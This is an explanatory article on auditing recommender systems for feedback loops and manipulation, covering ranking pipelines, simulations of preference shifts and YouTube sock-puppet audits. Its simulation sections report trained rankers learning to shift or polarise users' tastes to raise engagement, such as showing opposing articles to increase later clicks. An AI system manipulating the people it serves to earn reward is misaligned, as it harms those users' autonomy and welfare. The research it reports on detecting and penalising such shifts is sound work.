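# Auditing recommender systems for self-reinforcing feedback and manipulation from the outside

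## How a ranking feedback loop works and what an outsider can see

A recommender system, or ranker, is software that chooses and orders the items a person sees on an online platform, such as videos on TikTok, posts on X or products on Amazon. The list it produces is the person's feed. Amazon launched the first widely known large recommender in the late 1990s and Netflix followed in 2000, but social media companies mostly waited until the 2010s, according to computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). Early social feeds showed posts from accounts a person had chosen to follow, whereas a feed like TikTok's draws on the whole catalogue and depends far more on how people reacted to earlier items.

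The ranker learns from engagement signals such as watch time, likes, follows and skips. It uses them to select the next items, and people's reactions to those items become new signals, which creates a feedback loop. Critics fear that this loop narrows what people see and changes what they want. In November 2026 the European Commission, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, objected to the feed's "rabbit hole effect" under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Such a charge is hard to check from outside the company because most of the loop runs on the company's own machines.

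### How a feed comes together

A large platform has too many items to examine each one whenever somebody opens the app, so the first step, candidate generation, uses a fast, rough method to cut the catalogue down to a few hundred items. When X updated its published ranking code in May, it explained that its candidates come from recent posts by accounts the user follows and from a similarity search across everybody else's posts (X, 2026). For the search, one neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers and a second does the same for each post. The more closely the two lists match, the more likely the post is to become a candidate.

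A heavier model then predicts engagement. For every candidate it estimates how likely this user is to take each of several actions, working mainly from how similar users treated similar items. X's model covers fifteen actions, among them liking, replying, pausing over a post, and blocking its author. The last step turns these estimates into one score and sorts by it:

score = sum over all actions of (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

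The ranking system gives positive weights to likes and reposts and negative weights to blocks and reports. It then makes some adjustments, such as lowering the score of the fifth post by the same author.

Changing the weights can reorder posts even when the predictions about the user stay the same. Suppose post A has a 10 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance of a reply, while post B has a 4 percent chance of a like and a 3 percent chance of a reply. If likes and replies both have a weight of 1, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.07, so A ranks higher. If the weight of a reply rises to 10, A scores 0.20 and B scores 0.34, so B ranks higher.

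Engineers have begun to merge these steps. *Gryphon-v2* (Lipkina, Ulianova and colleagues, 2026) describes a single model that replaced a music recommender with more than 15 candidate generators and two ranking stages at Yandex, the Russian internet company. In a live test, the new model raised the number of active users by 1.41 percent. It still generates, scores and sorts candidates. Most generative recommenders, which produce item codes much as a language model produces words, only supply candidates to a separate ranker, according to *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026). The difference matters little to an auditor, since both designs take in user behaviour and put out an ordered list.

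### A fast loop and a slow loop

User behaviour affects the feed in two ways. The faster one works within a single account. When a user opens X, the system fetches their recent likes, replies and shares and passes them to the model as input. A like in the morning can therefore change the afternoon's feed without any change to the model.

In the slow route, the company collects everyone's reactions, trains the model on them, and deploys the updated model to all users. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes how this works at ByteDance, the company that created TikTok. One data stream records what users do, and another records the circumstances of each request. A program matches the two using a key unique to the request, and each matched pair becomes a training example that shows whether a particular user clicked on a particular item. Some reactions arrive days late, as when a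 shopper comes back to buy, so the system keeps unmatched records on disk.

The "slow" route, through updates to the model itself, can still be quick. Monolith can train in large batches on stored data, but it can also train on the live stream and send the most recently changed parameters to the serving machines every few minutes. The Yandex model also receives online updates, and the larger "teacher" model that supplies its training targets is refreshed daily. An auditor who runs an account for two weeks may therefore be observing a different model by the end.

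The records used in this training are a skewed sample of what people like. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) calls one source of this skew exposure bias. People can react only to what they see, so a missing click may mean that they disliked the item or that it never appeared. At Yandex, the part of the model that proposes items gets all its positive examples from earlier feeds. The part that ranks them also trains on items the user never saw, which make up more than 90 percent of the distinct candidates in one portion of its training. But the scores for those items come from the teacher model, which learned from logged behaviour.

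The slow loop can also have effects that no single account reveals. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, built a simulated shop from the purchase records of 2,191 Amazon customers and periodically retrained its recommender on the simulated purchases. Individual shoppers came to buy a wider range of things, but demand across the whole shop concentrated on fewer popular items. Someone following one of these shoppers would have correctly reported growing variety but missed the concentration.

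### A worked example: 60 percent and 40 percent

Take a feed with two topics, each filling half of it. The user engages with 60 percent of the items on the first topic and 40 percent of those on the second. This never changes. The ranker follows a simple rule: each topic's share of the next feed equals its share of the engagement in the current one. If p is the first topic's present share, its next share is

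0.6p / (0.6p + 0.4(1 − p))

The odds of the first topic, p / (1 − p), grow by a factor of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 in every round, from 1 to 1.5, 2.25, 3.38 and 5.06. These odds correspond to 50, 60, 69, 77 and 84 percent of the feed. After ten rounds the first topic has 98 percent of the feed, even though the person still likes it only moderately more than the other. The platform gains modestly from this narrowing, as overall engagement rises from 50 percent of items to 57 percent after four rounds and can never pass 60 percent.

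The loop runs away because the ranker counts total engagement. A topic that fills more of the feed collects more engagement simply because there is more of it to engage with, and the ranker treats the higher count as higher demand. If the ranker divided engagement by the number of items shown, it would compare 60 percent with 40 percent each time and keep giving the first topic 60 percent of the feed. Correct estimates alone would not guarantee balance, however. A ranker that sorted strictly by the exact rates would immediately give the first topic every place in the feed.

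Now suppose the person's taste shifts slightly, so that after each round the engagement rate on the first topic rises by one percentage point and the rate on the second falls by one. The first topic's share of the feed then changes as follows.

| Round | Taste fixed | Taste drifting |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 69% | 70% |
| 3 | 77% | 79% |
| 4 | 84% | 87% |

The two columns describe very different effects on a person, yet they are only three points apart. In a real feed, where topics blur and the supply of items changes by the hour, a gap that small would be easy to miss. Drift of this kind is also a standard assumption among people who build these systems. *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021), a study by researchers at Facebook, assumes that users lean slightly further towards recommendations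 that already suit them. In the study's model, without outside intervention, even a mild lean means that preferences and recommendations keep pushing each other in the same direction and never settle.

### Four claims of rising strength

Public argument about "the algorithm" tends to run together four claims that need different evidence.

1. The feed responds to behaviour.
2. The feed reinforces itself: more exposure brings more engagement of the same kind, which brings more exposure.
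3. The feed shifts what people want.
4. The feed manipulates people.

The easiest part of the loop to establish is that the feed responds to user behaviour. If two accounts that differ only in what they linger on receive different feeds, the feed is responding to that behaviour. Any personalised service should pass this test.

A feed can respond to an account's behavior without reinforcing itself. In the example above, the ranker that divides by exposure moves the first topic from 50 to 60 percent and stops. To demonstrate an exposure loop, an auditor has to hold the way an account reacts constant and show that the feed still keeps changing over several rounds. A single before-and-after comparison cannot distinguish a feed that has settled from one still moving toward 98 percent.

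A preference shift is a change in the person caused by what the ranker showed. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019), a theoretical paper from the AI laboratory DeepMind, separates this from narrowing by using one variable for the user's actual interest in an item and another for the internal model the ranker uses to pick items. The two can change separately. The ranker can narrow the feed around a stable interest, as with the 60/40 user. Repeated exposure alone can also drive interest to extremes, and in the paper's model this happens slowly even when the system recommends at random. A change in someone's taste while using a feed therefore doesn't show that the ranking caused it. The auditor also needs to know what would have happened under a different ranking.

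Clicks don't directly show what interests a user. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes two hypothetical students, Alice and Bob, who click on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicks because she cares about politics, and Bob because his friends are in the cover photos. Their records are identical, but an article on federal politics will probably interest only Alice. A ranker can be wrong about a user in the same way for a long time. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a field experiment, treats such gaps between estimated and true preferences as correctable with new behavioural data. When a feed narrows and then widens again, the ranker may have changed its estimate of a user whose preferences stayed the same.

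### What would count as manipulation

Manipulation has no agreed definition, even for humans. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) sorted existing definitions by which of four elements they require: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A recommender system has an incentive to influence a person when changing that person would raise the reward the system receives in training. Researchers test for this with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. If a path leads from the system's recommendation to its reward through the user's preferences, the system has an incentive to influence those preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans base their notion of "user tampering" on such a path. A ranker rewarded only for the next click has no incentive to change a user over months, but one rewarded for total future engagement might. Carroll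 and colleagues point out that short-term training doesn't reliably prevent the problem, because the company's repeated retraining and adjustment may select for whichever version of the system is more profitable in the long run. They also stress that an incentive can have no effect if the system lacks the data or capacity to exploit it.

Some authors therefore require intent, which in software means, roughly, that the system can be understood as planning how its behaviour affects an objective. Henry Ashton, one of Carroll's co-authors, has proposed a stricter test, which requires that the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause it, and benefited. To apply that test, an auditor must know what the system predicts about its own effects, and few insiders could state this for a modern ranker. But without a requirement of intent, the definition would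 also cover a system that tries items at random and occasionally does something covert, harmful and profitable by accident, which it seems odd to call manipulation.

Covertness is the oldest criterion for manipulation. On this view, a person who knows about the influence and accepts it has been persuaded, a person who knows and does not accept it has been coerced, and a person who does not notice it has been manipulated. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of chatbots, defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. Covertness is harder to apply to feeds because it is unclear what must stay hidden. Every TikTok user knows that software picks the videos, but hardly any could say why a particular video came next. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a useful proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it backfires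 in some cases.

The remaining criterion, harm, requires a baseline, which is hard to choose. One approach counts an action as harmful if the person would have been better off without it. The alternative could be a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's app or no app at all, and each gives a different answer. Comparing people with their earlier selves is worse, because people change anyway, often for the better, as when a news reader learns something. Some writers avoid the problem by treating every intentional influence as manipulation, but that definition would include a program that chooses maths exercises to help pupils improve.

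For auditing, a workable compromise is to define manipulation as a preference shift that earns the system reward and that the person did not agree to or would not endorse. This definition includes incentive, omits intent, and largely replaces separate tests for covertness and harm with the person's own judgement. By this standard, the 60/40 user with fixed tastes has not been manipulated, however narrow the feed becomes. The user whose tastes drift may have been, since the drift raises engagement and so earns the system reward, but the auditor still has to ask whether the user agreed to the change or would endorse it. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users twice, once beforehand (how much time would you like to spend here next month?) and once after the change. The second answer is weaker evidence, because the change in tastes may itself lead the person to approve of it.

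### The outsider's position

Nearly all independent auditors work with black-box access: they can act on the system and watch what comes out, but cannot see its code, settings or training data. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, put this into a compact notation. The ranker is an unknown function A. For account i at step t,

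A(S_i, H_i,t−1) → probabilities over the items the account may see next

Here S_i stands for the attributes the platform can see or infer, such as age, gender and location. H_i,t−1 is the account's history up to the previous step, a list of items, each paired with the account's reaction. The notation captures the fast loop because the history includes items that A selected. Writing A as A_θ adds the slow loop. θ stands for the model's current parameters, which change whenever the company retrains on everyone's data.

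Nobody can run exactly the same experiment on a recommender twice, as AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* (2022) observes. With black-box access, an auditor can open an account on X with a stated age of 25 and record the first hundred posts, but cannot go back and see which posts the same account would have received with a stated age of 55. The ranking also depends on other users' reactions, which will have changed by the second attempt.

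The usual substitute for rewinding is a sock puppet, an account that researchers run by a script or through an AI model. Morosini and colleagues gave several accounts on X the same written persona, so that an AI model would react to posts in the same manner on all of them, and varied one attribute visible to the platform. If π is the fixed way of reacting and Y is some measure of the feed, such as the share of political posts, the quantity of interest is

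Δ = E[Y | age 55, π] − E[Y | age 25, π]

that is, the difference in the average outcome when behaviour follows the same rule and only the stated age differs. Sock puppets suit the claims about response and reinforcement, precisely because the researcher can keep π constant. The same feature disqualifies them as evidence of preference shifts. A puppet has no wants for a feed to change.

Data donation is one way to study how real people behave on a service. European data protection law entitles users to download the records a service holds about them, so a person can request their TikTok viewing history, for example, and pass the file to researchers. However, volunteers may not resemble other users, and researchers cannot assign them different feeds. If the file lists only what the person watched, it also omits everything they scrolled past, which the ranker also learned from.

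Even published code can omit unlisted parameters, which are weights, thresholds and signals that affect the ranking but that the platform has not disclosed. Posts A and B above show how much one such number can affect the ranking. When Twitter released its code in 2023, it left out the relative weights of likes, replies and reposts because it adjusted them often and stored them elsewhere. It had to publish them separately (Narayanan, *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). Twitter kept the trained models and the data private.

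The remaining difficulty is that many signals reach the ranker together, so one output has several possible causes. Suppose a puppet in Manchester lingers on football videos, a puppet in Lyon lingers on cookery, and the first feed fills with football. The cause may be the lingering, the city, the phone, a cup final that increased football viewing that evening, or an internal experiment to which the platform had assigned one of the accounts. X's system, for example, looks up a user's IP address, followed topics, mutual follows and previously served posts before ranking. Running both puppets in the same city, on identical phones and at the same hours rules out several of these explanations. The auditor still cannot see the internal experiment, and can average out its effect only by using a larger number of randomly assigned accounts.

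## Simulated recommenders in which the change in preferences is known

Researchers can't directly measure how much a TikTok user wants football videos, so it is hard to check whether a feed changes what people want. In a simulation, the researcher programs both the users and the ranker. Each user's taste is a number in the program, so the researcher can compare it before and after the user sees the recommendations, or start again with the same user and a different ranker. Simulations are the only setting where researchers can test a method for detecting preference shifts against the known change.

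### Safe shifts and a penalty

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, built a simulation in which a user's taste is a direction on a circle, measured in degrees. Items are directions too, and an item that points the same way as the user's taste is a good match. At each of ten steps the ranker offers a selection and the user picks one item, with a probability proportional to

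(item's share of the selection) × e^(β × match)

The number β measures how consistently the user chooses good matches. At β = 0 the user ignores how well items match, and at a high β the user nearly always chooses the best match offered.

Users' preferences change according to a rule adapted from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences. Each user predicts what the feed will offer in future from what it offers now, and shifts towards preferences that such a feed would satisfy, while still giving weight to their current ones. For example, a user who is shown only football may come to like it because they expect the feed to keep offering it.

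All users start with tastes near 130 degrees. The researchers gave β one peak at 80 degrees and another, four times as high, at 270 degrees, so that users with those tastes are more predictable and yield more engagement. They trained a short-sighted ranker to maximise engagement at the next step, and used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to train a long-horizon ranker to maximise engagement over the whole sequence. The long-horizon ranker moved users' tastes away from where they started and bunched them in one region of the circle. The short-sighted ranker did the same to a lesser degree.

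Carroll and colleagues picked two "safe shifts", paths a user's taste could take over time that they were willing to treat as harmless, without trying to define a bad shift. They then measured how far users' tastes departed from these paths under each ranker. In the first safe shift, the user's taste stays where it began. In the second, it moves as it would if the ranker chose items at random, which approximates having no ranker.

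To score a ranker, they took the items that users picked under it and valued those items three times: by the users' tastes at that moment, by their starting tastes, and by the tastes they would have had with a random feed. If the first value is much higher than the other two, users like what they are getting mainly because their tastes have changed. The researchers also trained a second version of each ranker to maximise the sum of all three values, which penalises engagement that depends on a changed taste. These are the totals per run, averaged over 1,000 runs:

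| Ranker | By current taste (engagement) | By starting taste | By taste after a random feed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-horizon ranker got the most engagement, but its items had slightly negative value when judged by the users' starting tastes. This is the most informative result in the table, because nothing in that ranker's training referred to the safe shifts. The penalised long-horizon ranker has the highest sum, but it was trained to maximise that sum. Its engagement fell by 30 percent, from 7.49 to 5.28, a loss that Carroll and colleagues describe as slight but few companies would.

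Both baselines are open to objection. Using users' starting tastes as the baseline treats every change as damage. A random feed also influences users, and in this simulation it moved them away from where the trained rankers were pushing them. The researchers accept that their list of safe shifts is incomplete and that the method will sometimes penalise a harmless ranker.

### Estimating taste from choices alone

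The scores above use tastes read directly from the program. A real platform has only logs of what it offered and what people picked, so Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated logs. The network estimates a user's present taste from their history. The choice formula turns that estimate into a prediction of the next pick, and training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the logged picks. To preview a new ranker, the researchers have it offer a selection. They then draw a pick from the network's prediction, add the selection and the pick to the history, and repeat.

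On logs the network had not seen, its estimates of taste were nearly as good as exact calculation with the true rule of taste change. Its scores for whole rankers were less reliable. It estimated a sum of 8.91 for the unpenalised long-horizon ranker, against a true 6.33, and 14.87 for the penalised version, against a true 16.05, so an auditor would have correctly identified the unpenalised ranker as the worse one. But its estimate of the value of that ranker's items by the random-feed baseline was 2.05, when the true value was −1.09, so the auditor would have wrongly concluded that users would have valued those items after a random feed.

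### Why a ranker can gain by changing its users

Nobody instructed the long-horizon ranker to change users' preferences. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) points out that a ranker scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve either by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. The score rewards both, although the ranker's designers want only the first.

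Kasirzadeh and Evans built a small simulation to see whether a ranker would learn to change its users. The ranker makes 30 recommendations in a row to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The five simulated users differ in how likely they are to click on each type of source. The "strong left" user, for example, starts at 40 percent for left-wing articles and 10 percent for each of the others. Seeing an article from the opposing side makes a partisan user more likely to click on articles from their own side afterwards, up to a ceiling of 75 percent. The researchers based this rule, in much simplified form, on studies of political polarisation on social media.

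The ranker, trained by reinforcement learning, learned a three-stage strategy. During roughly the first quarter of the sequence, it showed centrist and left-wing articles to identify the type of user. In the second quarter, it mostly showed left-wing users right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked. In the second half, it switched to left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. For right-wing users, it did the reverse, mostly showing left-wing articles in the second quarter and right-wing articles in the second half.

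In the middle stage, the ranker gives up some clicks early to get more later. If it shows the strong-left user only left-wing articles, and their taste doesn't change, it can expect 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. If it first shows eight right-wing articles, it can expect 0.8 clicks from those and needs 11.2 from the remaining 22 articles to match that total. Showing the right-wing articles therefore increases total clicks if it raises the click rate on left-wing articles from 40 percent to more than about 51 percent, which is well below the ceiling.

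The centrist user's taste did not respond to opposing articles, and the ranker showed that user what they already liked. This suggests that it had learned where its recommendations could change behaviour. It used the same three stages on partisan users who had not appeared in its training. However, this strategy brought barely more reward than a crude rule that chose at random for the first ten recommendations and then stuck with whichever source had done best so far. Repeated retraining still led back to the polarising strategy, so an auditor can't conclude that a ranker leaves its users unchanged just because changing them would add little reward.

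An obvious precaution is to reward the ranker only for the next click. Krueger and colleagues tested this idea with a game in which a learner plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always adds half a point to the current round's reward but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A learner trained only on its present reward should defect every time. If it cooperates, it is giving up reward now for more reward later, which this training should prevent.

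With ordinary training, the learners defected as expected. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the learners then often cooperated. Each still trained on its present reward, but the selection step favoured those whose earlier moves had left them better off. Even without selection, three of five runs with Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, ended up cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time, although the learner gave no weight to future rewards.

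The same researchers next simulated a news service in which showing a user an article always raises that user's interest in its topic, and users return more often the better the top article suits them. Over 20 trials, population-based training made click predictions accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. The audience tends to shrink to a single type of user in this simulation, and this happened faster too. Because drift was part of the design, the finding is only that a different training method increased it while the ranker's goal stayed the same.

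A company's repeated retraining and adjustment can act as a selection step of this kind. In the simulated news service, the extra drift appeared only when prediction accuracy was above 60 percent. A weak ranker could therefore pass an audit that a more accurate successor would fail. Krueger and colleagues also tried rotating the learners among separate copies of the environment so that none would benefit from conditions it had created. This largely worked in the game but not in the news service.

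### From 50 to 70 percent

Even a large change in the click logs is ambiguous without direct access to users' tastes. Suppose a woman clicks on 50 percent of the cookery videos in her feed in January and 70 percent in June. Her taste for cookery may have grown, or the ranker may have become better at choosing cookery videos for her. Say the videos are all either about baking or restaurant reviews, and in both months she clicks on 80 percent of the baking videos and 20 percent of the reviews. If the ranker shows her equal numbers of each in January and five baking videos for every review in June, her overall click rate rises from 50 to 70 percent even though her tastes haven't changed.

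A log that records only topics and clicks looks the same in both cases. Labels for baking and restaurants would distinguish them in this example, but a ranker sorts by learned features, most of which have no names, so it can keep improving its choices within whatever categories an auditor uses. Exposure bias adds to the difficulty because an item's click rate in a recommender's log mixes its appeal with its exposure, according to *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026).

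Randomly chosen items separate the two explanations. In both months, the platform includes some cookery videos drawn at random from the same pool, so the ranker's skill doesn't affect which of those videos she gets.

| What changed | Clicks on ranked cookery videos | Clicks on random cookery videos |
|---|---|---|
| Her taste | 50% → 70% | 50% → 70% |
| The ranker's choices | 50% → 70% | 50% → 50% |

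A rise on the random videos would show that her taste had changed, but not that the feed had caused the change, since she might have taken up baking on holiday. To establish the cause, the platform would also have to randomly assign similar users to different rankers and compare their responses to the random videos.

Normally only the platform can randomize what users see. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Chinese video app Kuaishou did this for about two weeks in spring 2022. Without telling users, it replaced some of the videos in their feeds with random ones from a pool of 7,583. The published data contain 1,186,059 random showings to 27,285 people. The company kept the replacement rate secret to avoid revealing key parameters of its recommendation strategy.

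That comes to about 43 random videos per person, across all topics. To tell a 50 percent click rate from a 70 percent one for a single person, an auditor would need roughly 90 random cookery videos in each month, assuming a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of catching a real change. An experiment on Kuaishou's scale could therefore measure an average shift across many users, but rarely the shift in a single user.

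Random assignment alone doesn't remove the ambiguity. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* analyses a campaign on a large Chinese video platform that used clips of celebrities urging late-night viewers to go to sleep. For a random tenth of users, the platform raised the clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. until one had appeared in the user's feed. The campaign increased late-night use by 14.75 percent and total use by 2.18 percent, and use stayed higher for weeks afterwards.

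Because the platform chose the users at random, the campaign must have caused the rise, by changing the viewers or the ranker. The researchers argue that it changed the ranker. On their account, some viewers already wanted more celebrity videos than they were getting, their reactions revealed this, and the system began to supply more. This is plausible, since the boost delivered at most one short clip per person. But the ranker would also have supplied more celebrity videos if the campaign had given viewers a new taste for them.

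### Users played by language models

Some recent simulations use language models instead of formulas to simulate user behaviour. In *SimTok* (Sukiennik, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 20 such agents reacted to text descriptions of videos from a catalogue of over 4,000. The variety of what they watched dropped, and whether it recovered depended on how the researchers described the users to the language model. Variety dropped sharply and then partly recovered when the agents were given reasons for using the app, such as entertainment or escapism, but it stayed low when they were given personality scores instead.

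Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, ran a larger simulation with about 4,900 agents choosing office products and 19,400 choosing toys, all based on real Amazon histories. In each of 15 rounds, every agent picked one of five recommended products and the researchers retrained the ranker. By the end, the recommendations covered a narrower mix of categories in every comparison but one. How much users' lists overlapped also varied by ranker. For office products, the average overlap was 0.223 with a conventional ranker and 0.064 with one built on a language model, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical).

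Barlacchi and colleagues also used Amazon data and regular retraining, yet their individual shoppers bought more varied products. The results differ partly because they counted purchases, while Yang and colleagues counted recommendations. The simulated users' options probably mattered too. The shoppers sometimes ignored the recommender and chose from a separate pool, a fifth of which was products new to them, while Yang and colleagues' language-model agents had to take one of the five products on offer.

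The true taste of an agent run by a language model is also harder to specify. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the language model rewrites a description of the agent's tastes every five rounds, and the model's weights determine how that description turns into choices. The main advantage of simulation is lost because no equation gives a correct answer to check an estimate against.

The agents don't reliably behave like people either. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences*, gave agents an activity trait that should have affected only how long they browsed. Raising it also made them interact with items that didn't suit them, and their satisfaction scores rose because they had viewed more pages. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language-model simulators with 451 people on tasks done with an AI agent, not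 on feeds. The simulated users gave uniformly more positive feedback, and more capable models were not reliably more realistic. If agents on a simulated feed are also too positive, they will make an exposure loop look stronger than it is.

### What carries over to real platforms

The incentive to shift users' preferences is the finding that carries over most easily from simulations to real recommenders. Its practical effect is much less certain, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a set-up in which a long-horizon ranker would shift preferences.

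The predicted effect depends heavily on the assumed law of taste. A common form, used in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022), is

next taste = present taste + γ × f(present taste, item shown) + random noise

where γ sets the speed of change and f is the psychological theory. Under "mere exposure", people come to like what they see often. Under "hedonic adaptation", they get used to it and the pleasure fades. Curmei (2024), in *Feedback Driven Dynamics in Socio-Algorithmic Systems*, found that such theories produce distinct behaviour in simulations.

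*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) uses another law, biased assimilation, in which people move towards content they already lean towards and away from content they dislike. A ranker then needs very little information about a user, because it can find any item the user already leans towards and repeat it while their taste shifts to match. Under the same law, a ranker can also leave people's tastes roughly unchanged. If it has data on their initial tastes and the catalogue is varied enough, it can calculate a mix of content whose effects approximately cancel out.

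Carroll and colleagues' neural network learns from data how tastes change, so nobody has to assume a rule for it. The network still needs a formula for how taste leads to choice, because the same clicks could come from a strong taste and careless choosing or from a mild taste and careful choosing. When the researchers deliberately gave it a somewhat wrong formula, its estimates of taste stayed close to the best achievable. A wrong formula also predicted choices less well, which a platform could notice in its own logs. With real people, however, a platform can check only the predicted choices, because there is no ground truth for their preferences. If two models predict clicks equally well but disagree about taste, the platform can't tell from its logs which is right.

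An outside auditor would have trouble getting even that far. The method requires a record of everything the ranker offered at each step, including the items people didn't choose, and a way to run a candidate ranker on the simulated users. Platforms have both, and Carroll and colleagues propose that platforms make the comparison themselves before deploying a new ranker.

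## Scripted accounts on YouTube and the search for rabbit holes

On a real platform, nobody can read a user's tastes from a program, but researchers can control everything a sock puppet account watches. They have used sock puppets to test whether YouTube leads viewers step by step from ordinary politics into extremism, the "rabbit hole" that popular critics fear. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) ran 100,000 of these accounts in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*.

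### Giving an account a political leaning

Each account was an automated browser that watched 100 videos for 30 seconds each, or 50 minutes of viewing. A script drew the videos at random from one of five groups: very left, left, centre, right or very right. The videos came from politicians, news outlets, pundits and journalists. The accounts were not signed in to Google, because registering 100,000 of them was impractical. YouTube personalised their recommendations through browser cookies.

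To sort videos into the five groups, the researchers looked at who shared them on Twitter. They took a list of well-known partisan figures and counted how many on each side the people tweeting a video followed:

slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

R is the number of right-wing figures and L is the number of left-wing ones. If the people who tweeted a video follow 30 right-wing figures and 10 left-wing ones, its slant is (30 − 10) / (30 + 10) = +0.5. The scale runs from −1 to +1, with videos below −0.6 counted as very left and those at +0.6 or above as very right, so a video at +0.5 falls in the "right" group.

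The score reflects a video's audience, and only indirectly its content. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the audit, checked the score by using it to rank channels from left to right, and the order closely matched an established ranking (a correlation of 0.95). Scoring each video separately also picks up differences within a channel, such as pro-Trump clips from CNN. But a left-wing video that conservatives share to mock it would score as right-wing. A larger problem is that the researchers could score nearly all the training videos but only 33 percent of the distinct videos that YouTube recommended afterwards, because too few suitable people had tweeted the rest.

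### What the homepage offered

After training, each account opened the YouTube homepage, and the researchers analysed the eight recommendations that a viewer would see without scrolling. The first recommendation was a very-left video 58 percent of the time for very-left accounts and a very-right video 65.5 percent of the time for very-right accounts. Across all eight recommendations, these figures fell to 33.6 and 48 percent. Sixteen percent of first recommendations to very-left accounts leaned right, and 8 percent of those to very-right accounts leaned left.

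This is good evidence that the ranker responds to watch history, because the homepage has no current video to influence the list and the accounts differed only in what they had watched. The ranker also recommended channels the accounts had not watched. When Haroon and colleagues trained about thirty accounts on Fox News alone, nearly all the first recommendations leaned right, yet only 21 of the 176 recommendations they collected came from Fox News. Accounts trained on the left-leaning channel MSNBC showed the same pattern in the other direction.

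The researchers also concluded that the ranker favours the right. Centre accounts got a right or very-right video in first place 44 percent of the time and a centre video 30 percent of the time. About thirty accounts that watched a balanced mix (40 percent very left, 20 percent centre, 40 percent very right) got recommendations that leaned heavily right. But right-wing videos might be more plentiful or more popular with other viewers, and an outsider can't separate those causes from a preference built into the ranking.

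### Twenty steps down the trail

In the second test, each account opened a "seed" video, picked at random from all the training videos, and then followed YouTube's "up next" recommendation 20 times in a row, much as autoplay does. Depth is the number of recommendations followed so far.

| Measure | Depth 1 | Deeper in the trail |
|---|---|---|
| Very-right videos offered to very-right accounts, relative to their share of the seeds | 1.7× | 1.37× at depth 20 |
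| Very-left videos offered to very-left accounts, relative to their share of the seeds | 1.05× | roughly stable |
| Average slant of very-right videos seen by very-right accounts | +0.77 | +0.79 at depth 20 |
| Average slant of very-left videos seen by very-left accounts | −0.75 | −0.79 at depth 20 |
| Recommendations from "problematic" channels, all accounts | 1.2% | 2.5% at depth 10 |

If each group supplied a fifth of the seeds, as in the 2022 version, the share of very-right videos for very-right accounts went from 20 percent to about 34 percent after one step and about 27 percent after twenty. The researchers thought the share was still climbing at the end, but it was highest after the first step. A runaway exposure loop should look more like the 60/40 example, where the favoured topic gained in every round.

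The videos hardly became more extreme, moving from +0.77 to +0.79, or one percent of the scale. With millions of videos, that difference is statistically significant, but Haroon and colleagues considered it too small to matter much.

The clearest growth was in recommendations from a list of 4,150 channels that earlier researchers had labelled as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic. The list is broad, with categories for QAnon and white identitarians but also for socialists and religious conservatives. The share of these channels doubled by depth 10 and then fell, probably because the list covered fewer of the channels found deeper in the trail. Over the whole trail, 36 percent of accounts received at least one such recommendation, ranging from 32 percent of left and centre accounts to 40 percent of very-right ones. This figure is much higher than the 2.5 percent share because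 small chances add up over many steps. If each step had an independent 2 percent chance of producing such a recommendation, 33 percent of accounts (1 − 0.98²⁰) would receive at least one in twenty steps.

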